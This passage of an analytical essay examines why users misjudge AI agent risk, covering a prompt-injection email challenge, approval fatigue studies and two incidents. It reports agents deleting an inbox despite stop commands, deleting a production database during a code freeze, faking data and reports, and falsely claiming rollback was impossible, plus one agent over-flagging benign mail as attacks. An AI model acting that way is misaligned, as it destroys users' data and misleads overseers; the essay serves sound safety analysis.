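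The attacks were also a poor sample of what a real assistant would face. Failed attempts got no reply, so contestants mostly had no feedback to learn from, while a criminal might learn something from each reply. The contestants were all after one file named in the instructions, but a real attacker might be content with getting the inbox forwarded. A thousand-dollar prize is also small for a technique that works on a leading model, so anyone who had one may have kept it for a better use.

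One contributor to the thread, veganmosfet, reported successfully injecting OpenClaw, running the same model, through a different email connection that passed the untrusted text to the model as if the user had written it. This is a forum comment with no published test to support it. If the report is accurate, an assistant that resisted 6,000 attacks through one email connection was still vulnerable through another.

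Nobody measured how useful Fiu remained, either. Another commenter noticed that the agent had started labeling almost all incoming mail as an attack, including messages it would earlier have labeled as friendly greetings. An assistant that treats every email as an attack can keep a secret without being any use to its owner.

Willison (2026), in *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant*, found the result surprising. In March, when auto mode came out, Willison had been "unconvinced by prompt injection protections that rely on AI" because they are not deterministic. Willison's opinion in June was more favorable, but it still ruled out trusting an agent with anything irreversible. That modest change is about right, because the challenge should lower anyone's estimate of how often an ordinary attack works on a good model but is weak evidence about a skilled attacker with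 time to spare.

### Opposite records by chance

Most heavy users never run a contest, so their evidence is their own history with the tool. Chance alone can give equally experienced people opposite histories.

Suppose that one session in 5,000 with a coding agent goes badly wrong, for example by destroying work that nobody can recover. A developer who runs four sessions every working day completes about 1,000 a year. The probability of getting through that year without a disaster is

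(1 − 1/5,000)^1,000 ≈ 0.82

so about 82% of such developers have never seen it happen. In a company with 100 of them, we should expect roughly the following.

| Disasters in 1,000 sessions | Developers | Rate in their own record |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82 | 0 |
| One | 16 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Two or more | 2 | 1 in 500 or worse |

These people have the same tool, the same skill and the same amount of experience. At the true rate of 1 disaster in 5,000 sessions, they would average a fifth of a disaster each, so no individual's record can match that rate. Those who go by their own history will guess far too low if they have seen no disasters, and at least five times too high if they have seen any. Their combined record, about 20 disasters in 100,000 sessions, does match the true rate. Two of them can therefore disagree about whether the agent is safe without differing in temperament, and a shared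 incident log would do more to settle the disagreement than further argument.

A developer needs about 15,000 sessions to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one such disaster. At this pace, that takes fifteen years, and the model will have changed many times by then.

### What each role collects

Pooling removes differences that come from luck but not those that come from people's jobs. Attackers look for successes and keep them. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, reports that four research teams broke AI agents in four different ways within ten days in July 2026. A team whose attacks failed during those ten days had much less to announce. In *First Public Confirmation of Threat Actors Targeting AI Systems* (2026), a member of a red team (a group that attacks systems to test them) writes that the team had compromised, within hours, every AI system it had observed.

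The same agent can produce both kinds of record. If each attack on it has a 0.5% chance of working, then on average a researcher who makes 1,000 attempts a week will see five successes a week, while a user whose agent meets one hostile message a year will wait 200 years for the first successful attack. If 100 such researchers pooled their results, they could estimate the 0.5% very precisely, but they still wouldn't know how often anyone attacks the user.

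The user's risk is the number of attacks multiplied by the chance that each one works. Researchers can estimate that chance, but hardly anyone knows the number of attacks, and ordinary users are in a bad position to find out. The red-team writer spent a year asking people whether they would know if someone targeted their AI systems, and they almost always said no.

The first factor may also be rising. In August, Underhill (2026) reported in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* that criminals were developing tools to attack agents this way. A user's three years without an incident are mostly evidence about a period when criminals had less reason to attack agents.

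### Learning odds from experience

In 2003 Greg Barron and Ido Erev studied how people choose when they know a risk only from the outcomes they have seen. Participants chose repeatedly between two unmarked buttons without being told the odds, and saw the payoff after each press. They chose as if rare outcomes were even rarer than they were, while people who read the odds tend to give rare outcomes too much weight. Barron and Erev reproduced the pattern with a simple model in which people rely on recent outcomes.

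In 2004 Ralph Hertwig, Barron, Elke Weber and Erev separated learning about a gamble from earning money on it. They gave 50 students written descriptions of each gamble. Another 50 could press each button as often as they liked, with nothing at stake, before making a single choice that counted. Two of the six problems involved a 10% chance of a large outcome.

| Choice | Took the gamble after reading the odds | Took the gamble after sampling |
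|---|---|---|
| Lose 3 points for certain, or a 10% chance of losing 32 | 36% | 72% |
| Gain 3 points for certain, or a 10% chance of gaining 32 | 48% | 20% |

Those who sampled gave too little weight to the rare outcome, whether it was good or bad. They were twice as willing to risk the rare loss, but less than half as willing to try for the rare gain. Optimism could explain the first result but not the second, since it would have made them more willing to try for the gain.

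Small samples explain a large part of this. The median participant pressed the buttons 15 times in all, or about seven times per button, and the chance that seven draws all miss a 10% outcome is 0.9^7, or 48%. Nearly half of the students who sampled that little would never have seen the loss of 32, so they had no reason to fear it. Those who saw it once in seven draws saw it 14% of the time, which gave them some reason to fear it more than a 10% chance warranted.

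Craig Fox and Liat Hadar argued in 2006 that this sampling error was enough to explain the result, because the standard theory of choice under risk predicts people's decisions fairly well from the frequencies they actually saw. Tim Rakow, Kali Demes and Ben Newell supported this view in 2008. They gave some people written odds that matched what others had sampled, and the two groups made similar choices. A year later, Christoph Ungemach, Nick Chater and Neil Stewart made sure that participants saw each rare outcome exactly as often as the odds implied, which reduced the gap but did not eliminate it.

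In the largest review, from 2018, Dirk Wulff, Max Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig covered more than 70,000 choices by over 6,000 people. They attributed most of the gap to small samples, but still found a gap when sampling error was practically gone, so people seem to treat odds they have experienced somewhat differently from odds they have read.

For heavy users this puts most of the weight on evidence and less on perception. The 82 developers with clean records needn't be misjudging what they have seen, because the disaster simply isn't in their sample. Showing them the company's full log ought to help, but perhaps by less than one would hope. In experiments that Tomás Lejarraga and Cleotilde Gonzalez published in 2011, people who had both the written odds and repeated feedback chose much as if they had only the feedback. A published attack success rate may have little effect on someone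 with 1,000 quiet sessions behind them. (These were games with small stakes. A developer who might lose a week's work has more reason to read the log.)

### Challenger and the normalization of deviance

Organisations can also mistake a run of good outcomes for proof of safety. Space shuttles had flown 24 times without losing a crew when Challenger took off on 28 January 1986. It broke apart 73 seconds later, and all seven people aboard died. Rubber O-rings had failed in the cold to seal a joint in one of the booster rockets, and hot gas burned through.

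The sociologist Diane Vaughan spent years studying the records of that decision and published *The Challenger Launch Decision* in 1996. The design assumed that hot gas would not damage the rings, but it did on the second shuttle flight, in 1981. Engineers examined the damage, calculated that a safety margin remained and classed the damage as an acceptable risk. They did the same when later flights came back with more damage, and each decision became the baseline for the next. The night before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised against flying in such cold. NASA officials challenged their data, and Thiokol's managers withdrew the advice.

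Vaughan called this process the normalization of deviance, in which a group comes to treat a known departure from safe practice as normal because nothing has yet gone wrong. She found that the people involved mostly followed the rules. They documented the damage and took it through the official reviews. Only someone who compared the latest decision with the original design would have plainly seen the departure, and by then few people had reason to make that comparison.

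The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated the Challenger accident, found that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100, from working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, from management. Feynman pointed out that at 1 in 100,000, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

The shuttle's 24 safe flights in a row couldn't show whether the engineers' estimate of the risk per flight, 1 in 100, was better than the officials' estimate of 1 in 100,000. The chance of that record was 79% (0.99^24) if the engineers were right and more than 99.9% if the officials were, so both sides should have expected it. The damaged rings were much better evidence, because the design allowed for no damage. On one flight a ring had eroded a third of the way through, and officials described this as a safety factor of three.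 Feynman objected that the erosion was itself a sign that something was wrong. The shuttles eventually flew 135 missions and lost two crews, or about one in 68, so the engineers' estimate was much closer.

Feynman's account suggests that practitioners see risks that managers miss, because hands-on knowledge gave the engineers a better estimate of the danger. But according to Vaughan, working engineers had also accepted the erosion flight after flight, so their knowledge did not keep them from getting used to it.

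### Applying the idea to AI agents

Johann Rehberger, the researcher who later broke auto mode, brought the term to AI in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, a post on the blog Embrace The Red. Rehberger argues that a language model's output is untrustworthy, so ordinary software should check it before anything acts on it. Companies depart from this practice when they let agents take consequential actions on unchecked output. Most of the time it goes well, and they gradually drop human oversight "because 'it worked last time.'" This happens through temporary shortcuts that become the new baseline, rather than through a single reckless decision, and competition discourages anyone from going back. As an example, Rehberger notes that vendors now push agents on users while warning that the same agents might compromise their computers.

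Willison (2025) discussed the essay that December in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI* and worried that nobody would care about prompt injection until it caused serious economic harm. In *LLM predictions for 2026, shared with Oxide and Friends*, Willison (2026) admitted to running coding agents with almost unlimited access and thinking "oh, it's fine" each time his computer was not wiped.

One weakness in the comparison with Challenger is that users of AI agents disagree about what safe practice is, whereas Vaughan could show that NASA had departed from what its written design required of the rings. A company that relies on a classifier has drifted from safe practice if Rehberger is right that model output always needs an outside check, but it has improved if Anthropic is right that the classifier protects people better than prompts they don't read. Calling the change "normalization of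 deviance" doesn't settle the disagreement, because it means assuming that the old rule was right.

Dropping a precaution can also be sensible. Claude Opus 4.6 resists attacks that fooled earlier models, so someone who trusts it more than a model from 2023 may just be following the evidence. The warning applies better to people who relax only because time has passed without an incident, when neither the model nor the tests have changed.

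We also can't learn from a famous accident how often drift ends in one. Vaughan chose to study Challenger because it exploded. Other organisations have surely relaxed a rule without harm, and no sociologist studied them. We'd expect an uneventful year both from a team heading for a disaster and from a team whose old rule was too strict. Near misses are more informative, as they were for the O-rings, but successful injections often leave no visible trace, so a company using agents may have less warning than NASA did.

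### The disaster that keeps not arriving

People who warn of a major attack also have a track record. In August 2025, Willison predicted a major breach within six months, according to Screaming in the Cloud's *AI's Security Crisis*. In January 2026, Willison predicted a "Challenger disaster" for coding agents within a year, and said the worst version would be a worm that spreads by prompt injection and adds itself to the software packages its victims publish. Willison acknowledged that a headline-grabbing attack is always predicted to come soon, and "every six months it doesn't happen". Lenny's Newsletter's *An AI state of the union* repeats the prediction later in 2026.

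Several events in 2026 came close. Willison describes how an attacker put an injection in the title of a bug report, took over the release process of Cline, a coding agent, and published a compromised version, which only installed OpenClaw. In another case, hackers took over high-profile Instagram accounts by asking Meta's support chatbot to link the accounts to a new email address. People were harmed, but the attackers hid no instructions, and Willison thought the attack hardly qualified as prompt injection.

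The Miasma worm, analysed in SafeDep's *Config Files That Run Code*, looks more like the January forecast. It spread through software packages and planted malicious code in the configuration files of seven developer tools, including Claude Code. But those files run commands automatically when someone opens a project or installs its packages, so the worm didn't need to fool a model. In July, an attack on Hugging Face, the company that hosts much of the world's open AI software, made headlines, but it was an accident. Willison (2026) called it *OpenAI's accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face*.

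All four had happened by 8 August, when Willison still treated the prediction as open. More flaws came to light in the autumn. *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* (Trent, 2026) describes Plugin4Shell, a flaw disclosed by researchers in September that let an attacker run code through four major coding agents without the user clicking anything. A reported flaw is not in itself a disaster, and by early December 2026 no publicly known attack appears to have met the January description, in which an adversary hijacks a coding agent and does enough damage for the result to be called a disaster. The August 2025 forecast did not come true by its deadline, unless the Cline attack counts as major.

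These misses are evidence, and they can be judged with the same arithmetic as Fiu's mailbox. Willison named prompt injection in September 2022, just over eight half-years ago. If the chance of a headline disaster had been 50% in each half-year, the probability of eight in a row without one would have been 0.4%, so anyone who was that confident was wrong. If the chance was 10%, that probability is 43%, and the record is only weak evidence against that estimate. But 10% per half-year is 19% per year, which is high for something that might spread through the world's software.

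Even this wrongly treats the half-years as alike. In 2022 few people had an agent that could delete a file, whereas in 2026 many people leave one running unattended. The early quiet years are therefore weak evidence about the present, just as Fiu's record with Opus 4.6 is weak evidence about a different model. Willison gave no probability for the January forecast and didn't list what would count, so even a quiet December won't show how wrong it was.

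## Familiarity: how approval habits change with use

A developer working with an agent may see dozens of permission prompts in an afternoon, nearly all for harmless actions such as running a test. After a while, many people stop paying close attention to what they approve, which Anthropic calls approval fatigue. This can happen because familiarity makes people feel safe, but it can also happen for reasons that don't involve feeling safe.

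### Why someone might stop reading prompts

One possibility is habituation, in which people respond less to something as it repeats. Habituation affects attention, so it can happen without changing the developer's opinion of the agent. *When information security depends on font size*, a study of security warnings, distinguishes habituation from a lack of risk awareness, which can also lead people to ignore a warning.

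Another possibility is lower perceived risk, where the developer now thinks a harmful action is less likely or less serious than they used to. If the evidence justifies this belief, for instance because the agent has handled 500 similar tasks without trouble, we can call it earned trust.

A developer may also skip the prompts because reading them takes too long. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents damaging files, and in 80 of them the user had let the agent act without asking. According to the paper, people who choose this setting accept the risk because they would otherwise have to answer hundreds of prompts per session.

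| Explanation | What has changed | What we would expect to see |
|---|---|---|
| Habituation | Attention | People miss more as prompts pile up, and recover after a break or when the prompts look different |
| Earned trust | Belief, for good reason | People relax on the kinds of task the agent does well, and check more after it fails |
| Unjustified drop in perceived risk | Belief | Estimates of the danger fall although neither the agent nor the evidence has changed |
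| Cost | Willingness to spend time | People skip checks when busy, but rate the danger as high as before |

The most direct evidence of habituation comes from a brain-scanning experiment by Kirwan, Bjornn and colleagues (2020), reported in *Repetition of Computer Security Warnings Results in Differential Repetition Suppression Effects*. They showed 22 people 20 security warnings and 20 ordinary screenshots, six times each in random order. Activity in brain areas that process images kept falling with each repetition. Some other areas responded more strongly to warnings than to ordinary screenshots, but their response to warnings faded about as much as their response to screenshots. So people may stop responding to a warning without deciding that it is harmless. However, the participants only had to say whether each image was common in their experience, not approve anything.

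### From the first session to the 750th

The largest body of evidence is Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), published in February. Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions behind them let the agent run with no manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more. They stopped it in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people who had used it around ten times. (A turn runs from when Claude starts working until it stops.)

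The first pair of figures suggests that users become complacent and stop checking when they have had no trouble. Anthropic prefers another reading, in which experienced users watch the work and intervene when something goes wrong instead of approving every step. It takes the rise in interruptions as a sign of "some form of active monitoring".

Interruptions are a weak measure of vigilance, though, because stopping an agent doesn't always mean catching a dangerous command. In Anthropic's breakdown, users supplied missing technical context or corrections in 32% of interruptions, and stopped Claude because it was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%. In another 7%, they had already got enough help to continue alone.

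The rise in interruptions from 5% to 9% of turns could also reflect longer turns. If experienced users' turns last 1.8 times as long, they interrupt no more often per minute of work. Anthropic adds that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input. It also notes that Claude Code required manual approval by default at the time, so part of the rise in automatic approval may be people finding the setting they wanted. People who reach 750 sessions liked the agent enough to keep using it, so they may have differed from other users at the start.

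Anthropic's figures for its own staff are better explained by earned trust. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. It makes sense to step in less when the agent fails less. Yet Anthropic treats both this fall in interventions and the rise in customers' interruptions as good news. The two measures differ, but a count of interventions means little unless we know how many were needed.

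Separating the two readings would require counting the harmful actions that agents began on comparable tasks and measuring what share of them users stopped in time. If experienced users who approve automatically stop as large a share as new users who approve each step, they have found a way to supervise with less effort, but if they stop a much smaller share, they have become complacent. It would also help to check whether experienced users approve less readily after a model gets worse at something, as they should if their approval reflects earned trust rather than habit.

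*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who each reviewed at least ten code changes written by AI agents for public projects. Between the first and second half of each person's reviews, the overall approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%. From the first tenth of their reviews to the last, comments on specific lines of code fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. Approval of changes written by humans fell over the same months, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general.

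Yu and colleagues think habituation is the more likely cause, because reviewers whose trust was justified would approve more but inspect just as closely. That reasoning is doubtful, because reviewers with good reason to trust an agent also have good reason to spend less time checking it, and a change that deserves approval gives them less to comment on. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they had no direct measure of whether the agents' code improved. If it did, the rise in approvals could be reasonable.

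Developers' accounts suggest that several causes operate at once when they relax their approval habits. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 practitioners and then surveyed 115. About a third of those who answered the questions on permissions said they had become less careful with prompts over time, and about a third said they supervise an agent less once it has performed reliably. One interviewee said the prompts were often similar, "so after that, I stopped caring", and that the agent had also done well several times. Another, with three hours to deliver something, read nothing. A third interviewee had become more cautious after reading "horror stories" about agents. Salerno and colleagues therefore advise against treating repeated approval as a sign of what users want.

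### One dangerous command among dozens

In August 2026, when Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default, it published an experiment that tested whether people catch a dangerous command. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. They knew they were being evaluated but not what the study was measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so approving it did no harm. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused. Auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

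Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, and that testers refused only six that the classifier allowed.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Testers caught about 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked, but only 5% of those it allowed. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 commands, compared with 937 for the classifier alone, which is hardly worth the interruptions. A more careful reviewer would presumably catch more of the commands that the classifier allows. When Anthropic first released auto mode, it conceded that the classifier is "arguably a regression" for people who check every action carefully, but few of the testers seem to have done that.

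Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more other prompts. The classifier's rate stayed flat. The drop among testers is the experiment's strongest sign of habituation, but each tester saw only one planted command, so the two rates come from different people. Testers who click quickly may get through more prompts, which would put more of them in the second group. Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose the command's position at random.

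The 17% is arguably more striking than the drop, because most testers approved a plainly dangerous command even near the start, before they had much time to tire. Perhaps they were already used to such prompts from their ordinary work, or perhaps they didn't care.

The study's participants had little reason to care, because the project wasn't theirs, it ran in an environment built for the study, and none of their own data was at risk. A developer working on a company's live database would probably look harder. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, which justified a product change it was announcing in the same post. The post does offer some evidence from real use. Among customer sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But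 users chose their own mode, and those who chose auto mode may have been doing different work.

Anthropic's other argument is weaker. Users approve 97% of permission prompts, which Anthropic takes as a sign that many click reflexively. But a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of the requests if 97% were harmless. The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes, which may mean they think harder about plans, or just that plans are wrong more often than commands.

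### How rarity makes danger harder to catch

People catch a much larger share of dangerous actions when those actions are common. In Yan (2026), *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, 34 people from outside the software industry each approved or denied 18 actions in an assistant's simulated day. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, and participants blocked 59.6% of these. scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* describes a browser game in which about a third of the commands were threats. Players knew they were looking for threats and caught about two thirds of them.

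These tasks differed from Anthropic's in other ways. For example, Yan's prompts described each action in plain language, and people might have welcomed some of the unrequested actions, such as phoning the airport to confirm a flight, which 30 of the 34 allowed. But rarity probably matters a lot, because psychologists have found the same pattern in tasks modelled on baggage screening and mammography. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments in which making targets rarer alone raised the share that people missed from 10% to between 30% and 40%. Professional screeners and radiologists show a similar pattern to novices.

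According to Caruso and colleagues, the main reason is that people start to demand more evidence before they decide that a target is present. Up to a point, that is rational. Suppose that 80% of dangerous commands contain an unfamiliar web address, and so do 5% of safe ones. If one command in three is dangerous, the probability that a command with such an address is dangerous is

(1/3 × 0.8) / (1/3 × 0.8 + 2/3 × 0.05) ≈ 89%

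and anyone should refuse it. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, the same calculation gives

(0.001 × 0.8) / (0.001 × 0.8 + 0.999 × 0.05) ≈ 1.6%

and refusing every such command would block about 60 safe ones for each dangerous one. A reviewer who lets more of them through has adjusted sensibly to the odds. Yet a 1.6% chance of losing a database still justifies a ten-second look, and it's the look that people tend to skip.

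Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) offer a different explanation in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*. They had 60 people search for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials, and concluded that people miss rare targets mainly because their attention drifts. If that is what happened to Anthropic's testers, they never really considered whether the dangerous command was acceptable.

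### Careful with code, less careful with commands

For *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed 203 developers in August and September about their work with coding agents. They asked how often the developers approved seven kinds of action without close review, from reading passwords and other secrets to contacting outside services. Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one kind of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers. This difference is small enough that it could be due to chance.

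So being careful with code doesn't make someone noticeably more careful with commands. This makes some sense, because code stays on the screen and can be read again, while people answering a prompt must interrupt other work to predict what a command will do. The 61% also includes even someone who scrutinises six kinds of action and approves the seventh without close review, which Wu and colleagues point out can be reasonable when the action is familiar or low-risk.

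Wu and colleagues' most surprising result is that 70% of developers who knew of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents often approved some kind of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The first group made up 73% of developers. Their odds were still 2.76 times as high after adjusting for how often and how long people had used agents and how they were recruited. Because the second group had only 46 people, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 1.3 to 5.8.

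The survey took place at a single time, so it can't show whether learning about incidents makes people careless. Carelessness might come first, since someone who approves commands freely is more likely to have an agent do something alarming and so to know of an incident. People who tend to tick many boxes on a survey would also appear both more aware and less careful.

The number of prompts developers get could also affect both whether they know of an incident and how closely they review what they approve. Suppose that 120 of 200 developers get many prompts a day and the other 80 get few. Of the busy group, 90% have heard of an incident and 80% often approve something without close review. In the quieter group, the figures are 45% and 35%. Within each group, knowing of an incident makes no difference to how people approve. Yet across both groups, 99 of the 144 developers who know of an incident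 often approve without close review, or 69%, compared with 25 of the 56 who don't, or 45%. This gap is close to the one Wu and colleagues found. They adjusted for how often people use agents, but not for the number of prompts people get or the kind of work they do.

The survey suggests that knowing about failures isn't enough to make people careful. Developers on safety-critical systems also reported approving more often without close review, for six of the seven kinds of action. Differences between developers accounted for 27.6% of the variation in how much independence they gave their agents, while differences between activities, such as testing or planning, accounted for only 2.1%. Temperament could explain some of the differences between developers, but so could employers' rules or a good sandbox.

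### Approving a command and believing it is safe

Anthropic's two studies and the survey by Wu and colleagues measured what people do, or say they do, not whether they think hallucination is fixable or how likely they think an agent is to fall for a prompt injection. Behavior is a poor guide to these beliefs, as Simon Willison's long use of Claude Code without permission checks illustrates. In the study by Salerno and colleagues, 82% were more willing to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment, but they could still have thought the agent itself quite dangerous.

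A pessimist might stop reading prompts because they think reading wouldn't help. Willison describes an attack in which a software package's instructions tell the agent to download model files before running the tests, using a tool that steals data. An alert developer could easily approve this because it looks like an ordinary setup step. The command that players of the browser game missed most often, at 65%, also looked routine. It ran a script that sent data to an outside server, and the log above the prompt showed the script's contents.

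Optimists and pessimists therefore have little reason to disagree about approval fatigue, and even Willison accepts that it is real. The data matter for containment, because a system that depends on a tired person to refuse dangerous commands is barely contained if that person refuses one in seven of them. The data don't show how often models hallucinate or whether a determined attacker can succeed.

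They also do not test the prediction that familiarity lowers people's estimates of injection risk about as much as their estimates of hallucination risk. A study could test this by asking the same developers for both estimates every month and logging which approval prompts they read. If the developers read fewer prompts but their estimates stay the same, the cause is habituation or the effort of reading, not a changed belief.

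## Perceived control: when agents deleted their users' data

A user can write down in advance what an agent must not do, instead of approving its actions one by one. Summer Yue and Jason Lemkin both did this, and their agents deleted their data anyway. Both cases were accidents in ordinary use, with no attacker involved, and they bear on whether anything limits the damage when such accidents happen. They also raise the question of how much control users believe they have, and questionnaire studies have linked perceived control to unrealistic optimism.

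### Summer Yue's inbox

Yue is director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, where she works on making AI systems do what people intend. In February 2026 she was using OpenClaw, the same open-source assistant that ran the email challenge, to sort her mail. According to her account, which Willison (2026) reproduced on 23 February, she had asked the agent to check her real inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to."

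This had worked for weeks on what Yue called a toy inbox, but her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so when a long session reaches that limit, the software replaces earlier parts of the conversation with a summary. Yue said her instruction got lost in the process.

Yue's screenshot shows the agent running commands to trash everything older than 15 February that wasn't on a list to keep. At 6:00 pm she asked what it was doing. She wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03, but the agent carried on. She couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to its computer and shut down its processes. By then it had deleted hundreds of emails, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*.

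When someone asked whether she had been testing the agent's guardrails or had made a rookie mistake, Yue replied, "Rookie mistake tbh", and said the weeks of success had made her overconfident. The loss of the instruction explains why the agent didn't ask first, but not why it started deleting when its task was to make suggestions. Another user suspected leftover instructions telling the agent to be proactive. Yue answered that she had already removed all the ones she could find and hadn't figured this part out.

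She would not have learned of the risk by testing on the toy inbox for more weeks. If a small inbox never triggers compaction, 2,000 successful runs provide no more evidence than 20 about what happens after compaction.

Within about two days, OpenClaw's developers changed how users can stop the agent. According to the release notes (OpenClaw, 2026), version 2026.2.24 added phrases that abort a run, including "stop openclaw" and "do not do that". These match two of Yue's messages, although the notes don't mention her. The phrase has to be the whole message, and "Stop don't do anything" isn't among the examples. In June, the Openclaw Newsletter listed a fix for a related fault, in which the stop command had no effect during a long compaction the user had started. These changes can cut an accident short, but they don't prevent one.

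### Jason Lemkin's database

Lemkin is a technology investor who founded SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs. In July 2025 he was trying out Replit, a service that builds software from plain-language descriptions. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) follows his posts day by day. On 12 July he was delighted to have built a prototype in a few hours. On 17 July he called Replit the most addictive app he had used since childhood. He wrote that he was "locked in" and reported $607.70 in extra charges over three and a half days.

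He had therefore had only a few days of success with the agent, and his results were already mixed. On 18 July he complained that it had been covering up bugs with fake data and fake reports. Tom's Hardware describes him as still positive on balance the day before he found the database gone.

Lemkin had declared a freeze, with a written directive for "NO MORE CHANGES without explicit permission". The agent still deleted a live database with records on 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies.

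Software teams usually keep a development copy of a system for experiments, separate from the production version that holds real data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the agent had been working in development but deleted data from production. His response, quoted in Fortune (2025), was "Unacceptable and should never be possible". When Lemkin questioned the agent, it replied that it had panicked after its queries came back empty. That reply is poor evidence of the cause, because a model can generate a plausible reason for its behavior whether or not the reason is true.

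The agent then made the accident look worse with a hallucination, telling Lemkin that a rollback, which restores an earlier version, could not recover the database. On 19 July he reported that the rollback had worked. The Stack points out that Replit's quick-start guide said rollbacks covered database changes.

Lemkin later told Fortune that "the same things would have happened" even if he had known more about AI, but that he would have challenged the claim that the data was gone. On 20 July he posted that there was "no way to enforce a code freeze" in apps like Replit, and that Replit had broken his latest freeze within seconds. He also said he had told the agent "eleven times in ALL CAPS" not to do something, but The Register reports that remark alongside a different failure, in which the agent created a database of 4,000 fictional people.

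Replit's response went further than OpenClaw's. Masad announced automatic separation of development and production databases, better rollbacks, and work on a mode that lets users plan with the agent without risking their code. Lemkin kept using Replit after what he called "mega improvements", according to SFist (2025).

### Written rules and enforced limits

Yue's instruction and Lemkin's freeze were both text for a model to read. Such text makes some actions less likely, but the model can lose it, as in Yue's case, or fail to follow it, as apparently happened in Lemkin's. A limit can also be enforced outside the model. If the agent's login allows it to read mail but not delete it, the mail server will reject a deletion whatever the model generates.

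OpenClaw's documentation makes the same distinction. It describes guardrails in the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives, as "soft guidance only", and says that hard enforcement comes from measures such as tool policies, permission prompts and sandboxing. But it also says that the default for a single trusted user is to run commands without permission prompts. If Yue was using that default, the sentence she typed was her only approval step.

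Several safeguards might have protected her inbox, and they differ in what they depend on.

| Safeguard | What it depends on | Likely effect on Yue's accident |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction typed in the chat | The model | Failed after compaction |
| Same instruction in a file that the software reloads after compaction | The model | Might have prevented it |
| Permission prompt before each command | Software and the user's attention | Would have prevented it if Yue had refused |
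| Sandbox with restricted network access | Software | None, if the agent could still reach the mailbox |
| Mail access without the right to delete | The mail server | Would have prevented it |
| Stop phrase that the software recognises | Software and a quick user | Would have shortened it |

A code change to OpenClaw, *feat(compaction): make post-compaction context sections configurable*, lets users choose which sections of a rules file to reload after compaction. By default, these include one headed "Red Lines". A rule in that section should be more likely to survive a long session than one typed in the chat, but the model may still fail to follow it.

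Enforced limits don't stop an agent from doing damage with the access they allow. NVIDIA's *Which Open-Source Stack Adds Policy-Based Security Guardrails to an OpenClaw Assistant?* (2026) describes a product that intercepts the agent's attempts to contact any host not on an approved list. But anyone who wants an agent to sort their mail has to approve the mail server, and the agent could then delete messages there.

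A written rule can feel more reliable than it is because it looks just like an enforced limit as long as the agent follows it. Suppose an agent would delete something without asking in 20% of sessions, and a written rule cuts that to 1%. A user who runs 30 sessions has a 74% chance (0.99^30) of never seeing the agent break the rule. If the rule then drops out of the conversation during a long session, the risk returns to 20%, but a user who has never seen the agent break it has no reason to feel less in control.

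The natural response to a failure is to write another rule. After the deletion, Yue's agent told her it had saved a "hard rule" to its memory requiring it to show her a plan and get approval before acting, and added, "It won't happen again." A saved rule may last longer than a chat message, but calling it hard doesn't make software enforce it.

These two cases are weaker evidence about perceived control than they look. Yue blamed her overconfidence on the weeks of success, so familiarity and an unrepresentative test explain it at least as well as the comfort of having written an instruction. Lemkin was already complaining that the agent deceived him, so he can hardly have felt fully in control of it.

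An experiment could test this idea by having half the participants write rules for an agent and giving each of the others one writer's rules word for word. Everyone would estimate how often the agent will break the rules, and the researchers would then run it a few thousand times to measure how often it does. If the writers expect fewer violations than the people who received identical text, writing the rules has made them feel more in control without giving them more control. Another group, whose agent has enforced limits, would show whether people trust those limits more than written rules.

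### What developers at IBM rely on

Developers who build agents for other people also depend on written rules. For *The Perils of Agency* (2026), Lee, He and colleagues interviewed 35 IBM developers from different product teams, all of whom had tried to reduce the risks of an agent they were building. Each developer ranked five risks to their own product, then listed the causes and consequences of one risk and the safeguards against it.

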